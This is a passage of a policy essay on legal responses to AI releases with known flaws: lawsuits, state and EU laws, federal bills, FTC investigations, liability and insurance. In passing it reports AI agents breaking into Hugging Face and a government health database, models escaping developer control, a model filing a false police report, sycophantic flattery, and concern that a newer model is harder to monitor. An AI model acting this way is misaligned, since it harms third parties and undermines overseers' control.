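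The June release shows how strong the pressure to sell still was. Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share sale that month, according to Fortune (2026), although this does not prove that the sale determined the release date. Fable 5's safeguards at first downgraded some requests without notifying users. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

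On 26 August, Sabin reported that OpenAI was still pausing some model work and delaying Astra while it reconsidered its safety practices after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had released Astra by 15 September, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). That was only about eight weeks after OpenAI discovered its agents inside its own systems, and the delay to Astra itself may have been shorter.

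In the terms of the game, the breach had raised OpenAI's expected liability for carelessness. Alabama's attorney general had just subpoenaed OpenAI, other states had asked it to preserve documents, and a second incident would have been much harder to explain than the first. The delay may also have felt less risky because Anthropic and Meta were dealing with break-ins by their own models. It is unclear how much safer the extra time made Astra, since Hiscott and Hendrycks report concerns that the new model was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

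That September, the chief executives of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. They may well have meant it. In the game, both developers would rather delay together than release together, but each would still release if left to decide alone. A company gives up almost nothing by publicly calling for everyone to slow down, until it has to slow down before its competitors do.

Two months would have been plenty of time to deal with several of the flaws that developers released. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days, and xAI needed about three weeks to block most bikini edits on X. Competition is therefore a poor excuse for not acting before release. It may be a better excuse for refusing to pause for a year or more, because no leading developer has tried that and nobody knows how much influence a developer would lose by doing so.

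## Laws and lawsuits aimed at releases with known flaws

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want an open-ended court order that stops the five from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on that day, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones by themselves.

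### The nonprofits' case

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The word "unlawful" lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws. The groups mainly invoke public nuisance, a harm to a community's health or use of property, which plaintiffs have used against factories, lead paint and opioids. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports the claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. The Bot Mutiny blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful in their complaint. These include deploying systems that hack other people's computers, deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, and trying to build artificial general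 intelligence at all.

The groups allege that the companies "knowingly created technology that poses catastrophic risks", in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). To prove that the companies knew of the risks, the groups mostly quote the companies' leaders. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* includes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

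Neither of these quotations is evidence of a known flaw, because neither identifies a fault in a particular model. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and followed it with a joke about the great companies there would be in the meantime. Amodei was guessing about the whole future of AI, including what governments and other companies will do. If courts treated such warnings as confessions, executives would stop giving them, and the public would know less about what the people building AI expect.

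The incidents in the complaint are better evidence. They include the Hugging Face breach, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. A company that keeps using the same model after such an incident has specific evidence of a fault. But the groups want to stop models that nobody has built yet, and an incident with an old model is only limited evidence about a new one.

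### Obstacles to a freeze

The groups first have to show that they may sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter a threat to its existing mission, as long as the spending was not for the lawsuit. This is why the four groups say they had to divert resources from other work. The argument may be harder for the Alliance for Secure AI, since it already works on AI. EconoTimes reports that the complaint describes Irreplaceable as having moved resources from elsewhere.

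The plaintiffs must then show that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. Hacking is already illegal, so a judge could fairly easily order a company to keep its agents out of other people's computers, but no statute forbids training a more capable model. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of control problems substantial but doubts that it entitles a court to suspend a whole field of technology. He also thinks the complaint too readily treats incomplete understanding as lack of control. Doctors, for example, prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what the drugs do.

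Even a sympathetic judge would struggle to write the order. A new model might be better at mathematics than the old one but worse at hacking, and someone would have to decide whether it was "more capable". A repair to a known flaw could violate the order if it also made the model more capable. California judges may decline to apply this law when that would mean setting complex economic policy, and a freeze on the five companies would be an extreme case. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, which predates the lawsuit, reported that lawyers were sceptical about suing to prevent an AI disaster.

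The lawsuit has an advantage over the cases brought by families and states because it targets five companies, while most of those cases target one. EconoTimes reports that the complaint blames competition for pushing the companies towards more capable systems. An order against all five would remove much of that pressure, but it would not bind DeepSeek or any American developer that the groups did not sue.

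Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny found no response in court from any defendant. In September Florida made a similar demand, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. OpenAI might answer this lawsuit as it answered Florida. Its spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that policy should cover the whole industry, "not just one company", though that objection is weaker here because this lawsuit names five companies.

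Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, mentions a separate lawsuit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. If competition law forbids such an agreement, the careful companies can't lawfully arrange a slowdown themselves and need a court, a regulator or a legislature to impose one on all of them.

### What each law requires before a release

A freeze would stop good releases along with bad ones. Most other laws and proposals aim at particular releases, and they differ in how much a developer has to do beforehand:

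| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What a developer must do before release |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Nothing specific, but it pays for injuries from defects |
| California's AB 316 | In force since January 2026 | Nothing, but it loses one defence |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
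| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as under SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Document the model and, for the most powerful, test it and reduce serious risks |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Face federal evaluation and a possible block |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Get federal approval |
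| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Work with government evaluators inside the company |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | In force for decades | Nothing specific, but it must not mislead or unfairly harm consumers |

### Liability in the EU and California

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. American courts are still deciding that question in the ChatGPT cases. Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured person has to prove only a defect, an injury and a link between them. The injury can be psychological if doctors recognise it as a medical condition.

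Several provisions would help someone harmed by a known flaw. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. A third party's contribution does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, so a developer could not reduce its liability for a prompt injection by blaming the outsider who wrote the hidden instruction.

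The maker can escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence. A developer can't use it if it found the flaw in its own tests, or if it avoided looking for a flaw that could have been discovered.

The directive has gaps. It does not cover damage to reputation, so it would not have helped Mark Walters, and the women in Grok's pictures could claim only if they suffered a medically recognised injury. It also does not count information as a product. A developer could argue that a flattering answer is information, much as Character.AI's lawyers argued that its chatbot's words were expression. Models already on the market stay under the old rules unless the developer changes them so substantially that they count as new. This exemption will soon matter little, because each company releases several new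 models a year.

California's AB 316 does much less. It stops defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Mukherjee and Chang illustrate that argument with a hypothetical. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user gave only a general, lawful instruction, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool.

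AB 316 stops defendants from simply claiming that "the AI did it", but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame others. A developer could argue that it was unable to foresee the AI's particular act, which is close to the same defence. This argument is weaker if the developer had already seen the behaviour, as OpenAI had by 5 July 2026.

### Disclosure

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a "frontier" model, one that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, which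 few other laws cover.

SB 53 does not require developers to withhold a model. Each developer writes its own framework, so a company whose framework lets it relax its safeguards when rivals are careless can do so and still comply. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. A developer could report a model's biology tests in full and leave out its sycophancy, because suicides in separate households, even if sycophancy contributed to them, are not a single incident.

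The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's law. Developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The ban would have come closer than any other American law to prohibiting the release of a model with a known catastrophic flaw, but developers would have made the first judgement of whether a risk was unreasonable.

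The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any risks found, secure the model and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to send the EU's AI Office a report justifying the release by the time the model goes on sale. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

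Computing thresholds are easy to check but crude. A company that learns to train more efficiently can build a more dangerous model with fewer operations, and so avoid duties that applied to its older, weaker model.

The AI Act is less clear about internal use. Bot Mutiny reports that the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agents that hacked outside organisations, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. The Act mostly covers models that a company puts on the market, and it exempts research and testing before then. If it does not apply to internal use, a developer would have fewer duties for a dangerous research model, like the one that led the Hugging Face attack, than for the safer one it sells.

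In September, the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which companies are to commission outside safety checks and track risks during training and use. EconoTimes notes that the accord has no deadline or penalty.

### Approval before release

Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block the release of dangerous AI models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison in the AI policy publication Transformer, each would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and arrange evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. None had passed by early December 2026.

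Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Without them, an official who wanted to block a model would have to argue in each case about what counts as dangerous, against a company with a launch date and a large legal team. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden on the developer, which could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is, this requirement would keep the model off the market, whereas a power to block would let it go on sale.

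The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This is the only one of these ideas that clearly suits models in internal use. Requiring approval before release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but an evaluator inside the company might have asked why the tests restarted on 7 July. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and each developer would probably release several more models in that time.

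The objection to government approval is that officials can also be wrong and have little reason to hurry. They are blamed if they approve a harmful model, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when they delay a useful one. The order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, over a jailbreak that seems to have been minor, also showed how crude a government block can be. An agency with its own evaluators and published standards might have tested the jailbreak first, which is a reason to build the agency before giving it the power to block releases, although a slow start has obvious drawbacks.

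Examiners who test only whether a model helps with weapons and hacking will approve a sycophantic chatbot, and its developer may then cite the approval in court. In the United States, makers can still be liable for many products that regulators have approved, and a sensible law would say explicitly that the same applies to AI models.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a new law. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents on safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

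Federal law bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The unfairness test is similar to the negligence calculation. It fits prompt injection well because the user usually can't see the hidden instruction. Deception is easier to prove because the Federal Trade Commission can compare what a company told the public with what its own tests showed.

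That comparison requires internal documents, and the FTC has a large advantage over the families suing OpenAI in getting them. It can demand documents before it files a case, while a private plaintiff normally has to survive a motion to dismiss first. The FTC could use a subpoena, for instance, to find out whether OpenAI's staff warned its leaders about GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2024.

The FTC has limited power to prevent flawed releases. It often can't fine a company for a first offence. Instead, it typically negotiates an order, often lasting 20 years, and fines the company if it breaks the order. Its rule against deception also constrains companies most when they make promises. Anthropic advertises its safeguards and publishes long system cards, so investigators have plenty of claims to check. xAI advertised Grok as willing to do what other chatbots refused, and Grok's behavior matched that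 claim. The FTC could act against an openly careless company only under its rule against unfair practices.

### Paying for a catastrophe in advance

Some lawyers think ordinary liability could deter most releases with known flaws if courts made it strong enough. Nobody would have to list the dangerous abilities beforehand, and the developer, which knows its model best, would decide which precautions are worth the money. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains that liability works well when a company knows more about the risk than a regulator would, but badly when the company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape being sued. All three conditions apply to AI developers, which makes it difficult to choose between liability and regulation.

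A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and removes a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. It is worth $10 billion to society, so skipping it would be negligent. But if the company is worth $1.5 trillion, as investors valued Anthropic in November, the most it can lose is $1.5 trillion. To its owners, the precaution is worth

0.001 × $1.5 trillion = $1.5 billion

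which is less than the cost. A company that cared only about its owners' money would skip it, even if it was certain that a court would find it liable for everything.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes a solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or destroys the courts. But a dangerous model may well cause a smaller accident first. Weil would have courts add punitive damages to the bill for the smaller accident, to cover the risk of the larger one that the company also ran. In simplified form:

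punitive award = (chance of the catastrophe × the loss the company could not pay) / chance of the smaller accident

In the example, the company could not pay $8.5 trillion of the $10 trillion. At a 0.1% chance, that is an expected loss of $8.5 billion. If a related smaller accident has a 10% chance of happening, the award for it would be $85 billion, and the company expects to pay $8.5 billion. It also expects to pay $1.5 billion for the larger event, so a precaution that prevents both is now worth about $10 billion to its owners, and they will pay the $2 billion it costs.

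This works only if the same precaution prevents both the small accident and the catastrophe. If a company could cheaply prevent the small accident without making the catastrophe less likely, it would do only that. Weil therefore wants the largest awards where preventing the smaller accident would also do most to prevent the catastrophe. An invented accusation against a radio host doesn't seem a good candidate for such an award, but the Hugging Face breach does, since better monitoring of escaped agents would help against both minor and disastrous break-ins.

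Weil would also drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness for these awards. Training and releasing the most advanced models would be treated as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives, so plaintiffs would not need to prove carelessness. Developers would have to carry liability insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models' abilities were.

Weil's proposal makes good economic sense, but American courts would have great difficulty with it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, an $85 billion award would be 1,700 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court added that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not in the case. In Weil's cases, the accident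 did not harm most of the potential victims. Congress could avoid some of these problems by charging developers a fee or fine for the risk, but that would be regulation, and an official rather than a jury would estimate the chance of catastrophe.

Those estimates are the weakest part. The award in the example would be ten times as large if the chance of catastrophe were 1% instead of 0.1%, and jurors currently have no experimental evidence that could settle which figure is right. Amodei's 25% wouldn't help them, because it isn't about a particular model or precaution.

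### Whether anyone would insure the risk

Compulsory insurance would give an insurer a financial reason to check the developer's work. An insurer that expected to pay for hacked databases would want to inspect the sandboxes and would charge a careless developer more, and unlike a court, it would do both before any harm occurred.

Anthropic has cast doubt on this. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned in the amended prospectus it filed two days before the nonprofits sued that "the scale of harm that could result from a catastrophic AI-related incident" might be more than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. In a prospectus, companies list everything that might go wrong to protect themselves from disappointed investors, so the warning isn't a forecast. It is still plausible, because insurers survive large losses by spreading them over many unrelated policies, which doesn't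 work if one widely used model fails everywhere at once.

The warning weakens the case for relying on liability alone. If neither the company nor its insurers could pay, the public would bear most of the loss, whatever the courts decided. The warning weakens Weil's proposal less, because his proposal depends on accidents small enough to compensate. But the punitive damages he proposes would create another insurance problem, because California and several other states don't let companies insure against them, on the theory that wrongdoers should bear the punishment themselves.

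Nuclear power offers a precedent for compulsory AI insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy a large private policy and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps operators' liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further damage. Reactors also need a licence and have resident federal inspectors, so nobody relies on insurance to keep them safe. A similar scheme for AI would pay the victims of moderate accidents promptly, and it would give developers a reason to complain about a careless competitor, because they would help pay for each other's accidents. The public would still pay for damage above the cap.

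### Harms that nobody can trace

Liability also fails if the victim can't show who caused the harm. Grok posted its pictures publicly under its own name, so the women in them knew whom to sue. Someone who loses money because an agent leaked a password may never learn that an agent was involved. If criminals used several open-weight models to plan an attack, the victims might be unable to show that the attack depended on any one model. GPT-4o's flattery reached hundreds of millions of users, most of whom were harmed slightly or not at all, and hardly any of those would sue.

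Poor traceability can also make monitoring unprofitable. Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of causing $50 million in harm, and without monitoring the victims would be able to prove their case only 10% of the time. The company expects to pay

0.10 × 0.10 × $50 million = $0.5 million

Monitoring would let staff catch half the failures, so the chance of harm falls to 5%. But it also leaves logs, which raise the victims' chance of proving their case to 60%. The company now expects to pay

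0.05 × 0.60 × $50 million = $1.5 million

Monitoring has halved the harm but tripled the company's costs. A company interested only in money would therefore not monitor its agents, and its lawyers could recommend this without wishing the public any harm.

### Whether penalties reward ignorance

Punitive damages add to this problem because a developer that doesn't test is less likely to face them. Strict liability partly avoids the problem because the company pays the same whether or not it knew about a flaw, so it has good reason to find flaws that are cheap to fix. It does not help in the monitoring example, where the evidence itself costs the company money.

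The better solution is to penalise companies for failing to monitor, separately from any penalty for harm. Mukherjee and Chang cite the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who argues that corporate liability should depend on how much a company invests in monitoring and policing itself. In the example, a fine for not monitoring would have to exceed $1 million plus the cost of the monitoring. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single fine would be too small even if the company were certain to pay it. The EU's penalty of 3% of worldwide revenue would easily be enough.

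Mandatory testing works only for flaws that someone thought to require tests for. A law requiring tests for biological weapons and hacking would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, and might have taken staff away from looking for it. A broader duty to investigate any credible warning might have caught it, but courts would have to decide afterwards which warnings were credible. Developers can also satisfy a testing rule with a short test that is unlikely to find anything. Outside evaluators are the usual remedy, provided that the developer doesn't choose their questions and dates. OpenAI chose both for the investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

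Whistleblower protection helps when a company knows about a flaw and hides it, but an employee can't reveal the results of a test that nobody ran. If the law requires the test, the employee can report that the company skipped it, so whistleblower protection and required testing work better together. Protection also limits companies' ability to keep results secret by involving lawyers. Tobacco companies had lawyers direct some of their research so that they could claim the results were confidential, and an AI developer could do the same with an embarrassing test.

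SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A warning about sycophancy would probably not concern a catastrophic risk. The act also does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so the two researchers who say OpenAI fired them over their contact with METR and other safety groups might have had more protection if they had gone to the attorney general.
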